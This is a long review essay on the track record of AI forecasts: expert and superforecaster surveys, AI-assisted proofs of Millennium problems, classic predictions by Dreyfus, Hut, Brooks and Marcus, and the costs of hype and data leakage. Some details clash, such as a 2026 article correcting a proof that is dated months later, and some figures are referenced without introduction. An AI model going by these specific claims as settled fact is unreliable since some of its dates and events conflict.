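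Todd's review concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. On time horizons, however, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did, at least in longer-term forecasts. The median superforecaster expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030.

### The largest miss: mathematics

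In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for solving each. By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Several surveys used these problems as a milestone for AI.

| When asked | Who | Milestone | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | AI can solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | about 2050 |
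| December 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI can solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | about 2054 |
| 2025 | LEAP experts | AI solves one or gives substantial help, by the end of 2027 | 10% |
| 2025 | LEAP experts | AI solves one or gives substantial help, by the end of 2040 | 60% |
| Autumn 2026 | Superforecasters | Someone solves a further one by the end of 2026 | 10% |

AI Impacts ran the 2023 and 2024 surveys. The first date comes from VentureBeat, which reported a median wait of 27 years, and the second comes from Todd. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes its surveys as very similar, so the median forecast apparently moved to a date four years later just before progress became much faster. But different people answered each time, so a shift of that size may mean little.

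In September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI used AI to solve the Millennium problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They showed that the equations can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the points where a certain function equals zero. These points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

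Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved that year, even though they already knew about Navier-Stokes, and it happened with about six weeks left. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050, so expertise in mathematics didn't necessarily help.

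djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months before December 2026. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the best single year had four. The count includes results that people obtained with heavy help from AI. Frequent mention is an imperfect measure of importance, but forecasting errors about this many problems are hard to attribute to one unexpected proof.

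Howlett correctly reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (*Scientific American*, August 2026) that Claude had not proved the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. The article was out of date within months, as was the March 2025 report on olympiad proofs.

The wording of these questions affects how wrong the answers were. AI Impacts told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year. On that definition, AI could have reached the milestone as early as the autumn of 2025, within a year of the 2024 survey. The phrase "such as" also makes the question broader than the Millennium problems, so AI had arguably already met the condition in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem from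 1946. The error is at least 27 years in any case.

The LEAP question is narrower and may be scored against AI. It resolves as "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI. That last condition could cause disputes about the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

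The Clay Institute is also slow to award prizes, because its rules require at least two years to pass after publication. If it makes no statement about AI's role before the end of 2027, the question for that year will resolve as "no", and the experts who gave it 10% will score well. That score won't measure how well they foresaw what AI could do.

One event happening after the LEAP experts gave it a 10% chance would be weak evidence against them. But their two figures imply a chance of about 4% a year until the end of 2027 and about 6% a year after that, so they evidently did not expect AI's mathematical ability to improve very fast. They also disagreed a great deal. A quarter of them put the chance of success by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

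### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd's review is useful because it examines the author's own mistakes. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster than its long-term trend for about a year, and nobody knew whether that would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was sensible because many short bursts of progress fade. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so those forecasts were too low.

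The time horizon forecasts seem to follow the older trend even more closely. METR's original 2025 study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth from 1.5 hours in late April 2026 to 3.4 hours at the end of December would match that rate almost exactly. If horizons doubled every four months, they would reach about 6.4 hours by then, close to Todd's forecast.

Mistakes of this kind grow with time. Someone who assumes a doubling every seven months when the actual rate is every four will be too low by a factor of about 2.4 after one year and about 14.5 after three. This helps explain why AI Digest's respondents did fairly well over a single year while longer forecasts failed badly.

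Todd also admits to having misread growth on a logarithmic scale. A benchmark score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and the same amount of progress might take it from 10% to 20%, so expecting only another two points next time may be too low. Scores can't keep doubling past 100%, so it is better to look at the odds, meaning the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved.

The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, an average of about three points a month. Continuing in a straight line would have given about 66% by mid-September 2026. Over the same 13 months, the odds of a correct answer grew 34-fold, from 0.02 to 0.69, and continuing at that rate would have given about 87%. The actual score was 94%.

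Some of AI Digest's respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified because they argued that benchmark scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. This argument is not reliable, because a few remaining problems may be much harder than the rest or have faulty answers, and either can keep a score well below 100%.

Todd had a further reason for doubt about mathematics. FrontierMath problems have known answers, while solving an open problem seemed to require new ideas. Todd therefore expected a long gap between AI solving the first kind and the second, and gave a 7% chance of a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. Many people would have found that distinction convincing, and it may still be right in fields where new ideas are harder to check.

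### How much does the pattern depend on the questions?

Scoring long-range forecasts early can make people look more pessimistic than they are, because underestimates can be identified before overestimates. Once an AI system scores 94% on FrontierMath, we know that a forecast of 75% by 2030 was too low. But if someone predicted that AI would do 18% of something by 2030 and the true figure is 10%, we won't find out until 2030. The Olympiad result has the same problem, since the question asked for the year of AI's first gold medal and could be settled in 2025 only because AI had won one.

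AI Digest's survey avoids this because all its questions had the same deadline. Five of the seven numerical outcomes were above the median forecast, though two of those five were very close to it, and the other two outcomes were below. The forecasts were much less pessimistic overall than the mathematics results alone would suggest, but the respondents were already unusually optimistic about the speed of AI.

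The questions also concentrate on benchmarks, particularly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. AI companies can train their models most effectively in these areas, so progress there may be unusually fast. Epoch AI notes that even RE-Bench, which is meant to represent AI research, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, while real research involves enormous code bases and many jobs at once. Williams suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over to ordinary tasks such as planning a wedding.

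Forecasts about the wider economy have held up better. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, thinks there have been none. This success is modest, because anyone who assumed the economy would carry on as before would have made the same prediction. LEAP panelists also slightly underestimated how much work people do with AI. Most expected 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

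Company revenue is the clear exception. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion by July. So forecasters have underestimated at least one measure of AI's usefulness, as well as its test scores. A company's sales can grow quickly long before they are large enough to show up in national statistics, which may be the only difference between forecasts of revenue and forecasts of those statistics.

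Survey results also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI. AI Digest's respondents certainly were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. If optimists were still more likely to answer, researchers as a whole expected even slower progress than the surveys suggest, which would make the error larger.

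Small changes in wording can move the answers by decades. In the same 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put full automation of all occupations at 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. The question was about what would be feasible, so the gap can't be explained by people keeping some jobs that machines could do better. Medians for such broad milestones are therefore much less trustworthy than forecasts of a particular score.

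Critics objected to the framing of one LEAP question, which asked panelists to consider slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and critics said there was no option for less progress. A member of the LEAP team replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Still, labelling so much progress "slow" could make faster progress seem normal. This would push forecasts up, so it can't explain why other forecasts were too low.

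The critics were clearly right on a second point. The first version of the LEAP report presented average forecasts as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but respondents had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The two differ because a respondent who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, despite also being certain that most panelists will choose something else. The institute corrected the wording. The forecasts for FrontierMath, time horizons and the Millennium problems come from separate questions and don't have this flaw.

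Almost nobody in these surveys said that AI could never do the things in question. A median of 2054 leaves a 50% chance of success before then, and the LEAP experts thought AI would more likely than not help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. They did underestimate the speed of progress, and for someone making plans, a date decades too late can be as misleading as "never". A mathematics department that believed the 2054 forecast in 2024 had little reason to prepare its doctoral students for AI that could settle famous problems before they graduated. The surveys did not cover whether anyone made such a decision, and OpenAI and Anthropic plainly did not delay their own work.

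## Predictions by well-known critics and enthusiasts

Unlike survey respondents, people who make predictions in essays and interviews choose their own wording, which makes the predictions harder to score.

### A collection of 257 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had assembled through a systematic literature search. Only 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. The predictions often differed by fifty years or more. About a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, which is near enough to make the work seem important but far enough away that the predictors would not soon be proved wrong.

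The paper's often-cited finding that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts' came from a mistake. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had mistaken a spreadsheet column recording how people arrived at their predictions for one recording whether they were experts, and both accept this. As a result, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared as both an expert and a non-expert. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives new figures from Armstrong, with the predictions sorted by the kind of person who made them.

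| Group | Expected human-level AI in 10–25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but the people trying to build general AI seem to have been much more optimistic than other AI researchers. They may have known more, or optimists may have been more likely to choose that work.

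Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012. All fifteen were too optimistic, because a prediction that human-level AI is far away can't fail until someone builds it. The collection therefore shows that early enthusiasts were often wrong, but it can't show how often pessimists were. Armstrong and Sotala also warned that dates are especially hard to predict when success depends on a new insight, as with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, rather than on steady work.

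### Simon and Newell against Dreyfus

In a 1958 paper, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

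None of this had happened by 1968. In 1996 an automatic theorem prover settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon and Newell were right that digital computers could do both, but each took nearly four times as long as they had predicted.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, attacked such optimism in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He noted that a ten-year-old had beaten Newell and Simon's chess program, and argued that early success on simple problems did not show that the same methods would work on hard ones. People notice what matters in a situation without checking every detail, and they use context to understand ambiguous language. Dreyfus doubted that programmers could turn these abilities into explicit rules.

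In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game to Mac Hack, a chess program from MIT. Seymour Papert, who was then working on *Perceptrons* with Minsky, mocked the loss in a 1968 reply, "The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies". It followed a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess" with one headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". Dreyfus protested that his remarks about chess described the programs of 1965, not every possible program.

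That was a fair defence of those remarks, but the paper had also argued that real progress on complex games and ordinary language would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, for which the brain was the only existing model. Deep Blue was a digital computer, as are the machines that run today's language models.

Dreyfus was largely right about symbolic AI. Programmers never managed to write enough rules for a computer to deal with everyday situations, and the systems that now handle ordinary language learned from examples instead. His mistake was to infer the limits of computers from the limits of one method. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong et al.) uses Dreyfus's critique as one of five case studies and finds that experts are generally overconfident, which was true of both sides in this dispute.

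### Go and radiology

A few weeks after Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". Hut added that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of learning the game. The second claim was a fair description of Go programs in 1997, but a poor guide to how fast they would improve. In March 2016, less than 19 years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

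Later that year Geoffrey Hinton made a famous mistake in the other direction when he told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now", because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) would do better within five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted this in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) and pointed out that AI had not replaced a single radiologist.

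Hinton had combined a forecast about reading scans with advice about a profession. Radiologists kept their jobs, which shows that the advice was bad but not how accurately the software read scans. One reason Marcus gave for the gap was that the systems mostly ignored a patient's written history, which a radiologist takes into account. In 2025 Hinton conceded to *The New York Times* that his 2016 statement had been too broad and should have covered only image analysis.

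### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judges that they have held up "pretty well", though overall they were "a little too optimistic". Many readers in 2018 had thought them very pessimistic. Some took offence at the prediction that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. According to Brooks's mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, the share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

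Most of the predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. This format favours pessimists, because such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens sooner. For example, Brooks predicted that people on Mars would use supplies sent ahead of them no earlier than 2032. Brooks now considers that date wildly optimistic but still expects to mark the prediction "not wrong". Anyone could get a nearly perfect score on such predictions by adding fifty years to every date.

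Predictions that also have a deadline are more informative. Brooks expected the next big thing "beyond deep learning" to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts the rise of language models in 2023 as fulfilling this prediction. But language models are deep learning, so he seems to have graded himself generously. Brooks admits he had no idea that language models would be the next big thing.

The predictions about robots have been more accurate. Brooks said that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, before 2028. By mid-2026 nobody had reliably demonstrated even one of these tasks. Brooks has founded robot companies, one of which has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He attributes much of the confusion about AI to people who expect ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change to move at the same speed.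 Differences in speed would explain how forecasters could underestimate AI's mathematical ability while Brooks was too optimistic about machines that work in the physical world.

### Marcus and the wall

Marcus's 2022 essay was more cautious than its title. He argued that "we may already be running into scaling limits", meaning that larger models trained on more data might be bringing smaller gains. GPT-3 was fluent but unreliable. Given a story in which someone added a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, it continued with the person drinking the mixture and dying. Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbolic AI, and mentioned a 2021 contest in the video game NetHack in which a purely symbolic program easily beat the best neural networks.

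The title was wrong if it meant that language models were about to stop improving. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That claim remains open, but it is much weaker than what most people would take "hitting a wall" to mean. His proposal to combine neural networks with symbolic methods has held up better. Some of the best recent results come from neural networks that write programs or use the proof checker Lean, which is a symbolic system. However, these networks have not needed the kind of built-in symbols that Marcus had long recommended.

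Marcus's reputation has risen and fallen with the news. In August 2025, Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *'It's almost tragic'* that the backlash to GPT-5's disappointing launch was validating Marcus. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" were likely to emerge "in the next one year", according to Taylor's collection, *2025 in AI predictions*. Todd recounts that Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy".

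AI disproved the unit distance conjecture ten months after Schmidt's forecast and helped to solve a Millennium problem four months later. "Pure fantasy" was plainly an underclaim, although one can argue that a world-class mathematician also chooses problems and develops theories. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but thought that current AI could not have found it without extensive guidance from a brilliant mathematician.

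A bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, offers a better test of Marcus's views. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check. A panel of judges will decide who wins. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, with the money going to charity. Those odds make sense for Brundage only if he puts his chance of winning above 10/11, or about 91%.

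Three of the tasks are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. To win, Brundage needs AI to do at least one of these, even if it can do the other seven tasks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably would not count, because Alpöge guided the work. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 54 early forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

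The bet is still open. In 2025 Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. Taylor judged that this was correct, and that AI could perhaps do only the task about understanding novels. GPT-6 Astra later succeeded on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that AI is now much closer to doing the video game task, though the ARC-AGI-3 games are simpler than most commercial ones.

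### Company leaders and AI 2027

Many predictions by leaders of AI companies have not come true by the dates they gave. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", and in early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor judged the first prediction mostly false and the second false "in the relevant sense".

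The harm from such errors depends on how the forecast is used. Todd thinks someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. A customer who plans to replace staff next quarter can't tolerate an error of a year, but a university designing a four-year degree might lose more by dismissing the forecast as hype than by accepting it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, contains enough numerical predictions to estimate its error more precisely. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at the leading company and then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own predictions with events and found that progress on the numerical measures had been about 65% as fast as they had expected. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%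 in a preliminary update.

One of their largest misses was the programming test SWE-bench Verified. They had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. The 65% also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, while counting each prediction separately would have given 75% even before the update.

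If progress stayed at 75% of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario places in April 2027, 24 months after publication, would happen eight months later, in December. That is a small error for a scenario that many people considered extreme. However, the scenario's most important events were still to come when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it. Companies can match the predicted revenue for a year even if AI never improves itself as the scenario describes. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's own central forecasts for fully automated programming were also both later than 2027.

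### Moving the goalposts

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained about sceptics moving the goalposts for AI in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, a blog post from 15 September 2026, shortly after AI had helped to solve the Navier-Stokes problem. He recalled that twenty years earlier even the most sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that AI solving a Millennium problem would be "the time to panic". Now that it had happened, he wrote, some of them denied that they had ever doubted it and named a new achievement that would change their minds. Aaronson called this a "neverending shell game" and admitted that he had been wrong about AI too.

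Critics answer that the old tests were poor measures of the abilities they had in mind. Many people once assumed that a computer would need general intelligence to play champion-level chess, but Deep Blue played at that level and could do almost nothing else. It was reasonable to conclude from this that chess had been a bad test. Marcus compares the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Deep Blue, because the proof relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and few other fields have anything similar. The comparison is weak in one respect, since Claude, unlike Deep Blue, also writes software and translates languages.

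It helps to check whether the critic doubted the test before a machine passed it. Marcus did, at least in general terms, when he wrote in his 2022 essay that the measures that improved with scale did not capture "genuine comprehension". But he did not say what result would demonstrate it, so nobody could have shown that a later model had it. His bet with Brundage largely solves this problem, because both sides agreed on the tasks and the judging in advance.

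Enthusiasts also change the criteria for their predictions. According to Brooks, a "self-driving car" originally meant one that needed no driver, on board or remote, but now means a taxi that can receive instructions from its company. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at traffic lights that had gone dark, and a backlog of these requests left cars blocking intersections.

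Brooks's own grading also has this problem. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo appears to have delivered driverless taxis much sooner, but Brooks puts such cases in a new category called "hemming and hawing" because people still help the cars. Brooks also predicted that such services would not reach 50 large cities before 2028, and now counts cars with remote help, which makes that prediction easier to prove wrong. But both changes are public, so readers can still apply the original standard.

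Graders can also change the criteria for a prediction after it is made. Amodei's forecast was about the share of code that AI writes, but Taylor dismissed line counts as irrelevant without saying what to measure instead.

### Lists of famous errors

Most lists of bad predictions come from people who want to embarrass one side. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. In September 2026 it counted one success and four failures, all of them optimistic predictions by Hinton, Amodei, Musk and Altman. An equally short list of predictions by Hut on Go, Dreyfus on computers and Marcus on Schmidt would make pessimists look hopeless at forecasting.

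We can't tell from either list how often each side is wrong. If 1,000 commentators each made ten predictions and 90% came true, there would still be 1,000 failures, more than enough for an entertaining list about either side. Hut's remark is famous because it was wrong by about eighty years, but hardly anyone quotes people who said in 1997 that household robots were a long way off.

Taylor found that the predictions collected about 2025 were mostly too optimistic, which seems to contradict the surveys, where most groups were too pessimistic. But Taylor collected notable predictions that were easy to find, and warns that people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to make such predictions.

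### Did they change what others worked on?

Dreyfus probably influenced researchers the most. Most of the field rejected his 1965 paper, and funding for symbolic AI continued. But Terry Winograd, whose program SHRDLU had impressed even Lighthill, came to share many of Dreyfus's doubts and turned to designing computers that help people work. In the 1980s, Philip Agre and David Chapman at MIT also drew on Dreyfus's ideas when they built programs that responded to their surroundings instead of planning every step. In these cases, a pessimistic argument led researchers to try something else, as it should if the original approach is weak.

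Marcus makes the opposite complaint, that enthusiasts held the field back. In the 2022 essay, Marcus blames "bad blood" between the two camps for the neglect of symbolic methods and accuses Hinton of trying to crush those methods. Marcus may be right, but neural networks were also producing better results in speech and image recognition, as Marcus acknowledges, so researchers had a good reason to prefer them.

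There is less evidence that Marcus's own pessimism held back neural networks. Companies trained much larger models after his 2022 essay, and Schmidt's critics did not stop anyone from working on mathematics. Aaronson estimates that OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for its Navier-Stokes solution alone. Unlike John Pierce at Bell Labs, Dreyfus and Marcus could only try to persuade people who controlled their own budgets. Company leaders, by contrast, can spend money to make their own forecasts come true.

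## What overstating and understating AI each cost

The harm from overstating AI is easier to find than the harm from understating it. When a company sells a system that doesn't work, customers complain and outsiders can check the results, but nobody can inspect a useful system that was never built. Counting known cases would therefore make hype look worse even if both mistakes did equal damage. Some of the harm from hype is also delayed, as when funders cut budgets after broken promises. In simple models, giving up on a good approach can do more harm than trying a bad one.

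### Products that did not work as promised

Thais describes systems that, according to their developers, could tell a person's political affiliation or criminality from their voice or physical features. Other systems triage patients, allocate welfare benefits or choose which employees to lay off. In many cases the developers had no good evidence for their performance claims, or the systems did worse in real-world use.

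Some of these products could never have worked. The computer scientist Deborah Raji and colleagues, whose 2022 work Thais draws on, call their tasks "conceptually impossible" because nothing in the data is causally connected to what the system is meant to predict. If a face contains no information about whether the person will commit a crime, a bigger network can't predict it from a photograph. Such a system may still score well in a test if, for example, the photographs of criminals come from police files and the others from social media, because it can learn to recognize police photographs. The claim that this product cannot work is correct and will stay correct however much AI improves.

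Some AI systems work in the laboratory but fail elsewhere. A tool that predicts disease from medical images may do well at the hospital that supplied its training data and badly at another. Marketing makes such problems worse. Amazon's sales material misrepresented how the police could use Rekognition, its facial recognition software. When companies exaggerate, customers, regulators and outside researchers have to check the claims, and they often lack the expertise or access to do so.

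Thais's examples don't show how common these failures are or how many people they have hurt. Hype doesn't explain all of the failures, since some came from engineering mistakes that nobody noticed during development.

### Data leakage

Researchers can overstate what AI does without meaning to. One common cause is data leakage, in which a model gets information during training that it would not have in real use, so its test score is too high. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 chest scans, but 300 of them are copies of scans in the training data. If the model gets all 300 right because it has memorized them, and 70% of the other 700, its score is 79%, even though it would be right only 70% of the time for new patients.

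In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, the list on the project's Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers across 30 fields.

Kapoor and Narayanan's most detailed example is the prediction of civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals reported that complex machine learning models predicted them better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the code of four papers that made the comparison and found leakage in all of them, which nobody could have detected just by reading the papers. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so each set contained information from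 the other. Another used variables that were stand-ins for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression.

Of the 41 reviews behind the larger count, 20 report both the number of papers they examined and the number with errors. Together they found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. Reviewers tend to look where they suspect trouble, and one review of legal prediction contributed 156 of the 560, so the 55% is not an estimate for science as a whole. But most papers in most fields haven't been checked this way, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that the total of about 650 is a vast underestimate.

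Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a paper with leakage may still have reached a true conclusion, but its evidence is insufficient. Their count also does not cover what happened afterwards, such as whether a doctor relied on one of the faulty medical models. Hype is at most part of the cause. They think enthusiasm for commercial AI may spill over into science, but they also blame pressure to publish and the difficulty of evaluating these models, and the oldest review on their list dates from 2001.

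### More code, but not as much more software

Even an accurate measurement can encourage overclaiming if people read too much into it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same calendar week one year earlier. The tools ranged from code autocomplete to agents that complete a task by themselves.

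| Measure of output | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but the two figures don't cover quite the same tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the fully autonomous agents, which can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30% rise in releases.

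Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with a single stage shows how much this matters. Let A be the amount of code and H the human work on it, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight. Output is then

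(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output increases by 24%. If AI could write an unlimited amount of code, output would still increase by only 26%. AI that could also review and test the code would raise it much further.

The researchers also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased, and a growing share had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

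If a team used to make ten releases, a manager who used commits to forecast releases would expect 24 with AI coding tools, but the team would actually make about 13. Three extra releases are still a real gain, so saying that the tools achieve nothing would be just as wrong. The study doesn't measure quality directly, leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and uses data that end before the models released in the second half of 2026. It also measures the gap between activity and results, not how much money anyone lost by believing exaggerated claims.

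### Did language models starve other research?

In June 2024, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had probably delayed artificial general intelligence by five to ten years. He said that the leading companies had followed OpenAI in no longer publishing their best research, and that hype about language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He considered these models an "off-ramp" from the path to general intelligence, and thought progress had been faster around 2015, when far fewer people worked on AI but they explored more directions.

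Believing overstated claims about AI can leave good ideas untested, just as believing overly pessimistic ones can. There is some evidence that research has become more concentrated. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the words and technical terms in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Their measure of the distance between two papers is 0 if the papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they share none. The average distance hardly changed in mathematics and physics, but it fell at a nearly constant rate in computer science as researchers concentrated on deep learning and later generative AI.

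The decline began long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021, which doesn't fit Chollet's account very well. Some of it may reflect more uniform wording and format rather than a narrower range of topics. Biology and medicine also seemed to be losing diversity until Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 standard phrases about things such as licences and authors' roles. They made no such correction for computer science, where papers have also become more alike in format, with the share that follow one common sequence of seven sections rising from 1% to 19%.

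Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" through 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025, or 19% of that year's total. The conferences grew so much, however, that the number of papers without such a keyword also rose, from about 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,100 in 2025. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, kept growing steadily. At these conferences, then, language models took a larger share of a field that was expanding almost everywhere. (Keywords may miss papers that use language models for another purpose, so the true share is probably higher.)

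Crowding out is more plausible in language research. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) reports that by 2024 over 60% of papers at the main language conferences were about large language models, compared with around 20% at machine learning conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban found that the number of papers on neural machine translation at one of the language conferences peaked at 64 in 2019 and had stayed roughly flat since 2022. But a topic can also shrink because researchers have solved much of it, or because a general model can now do the task.

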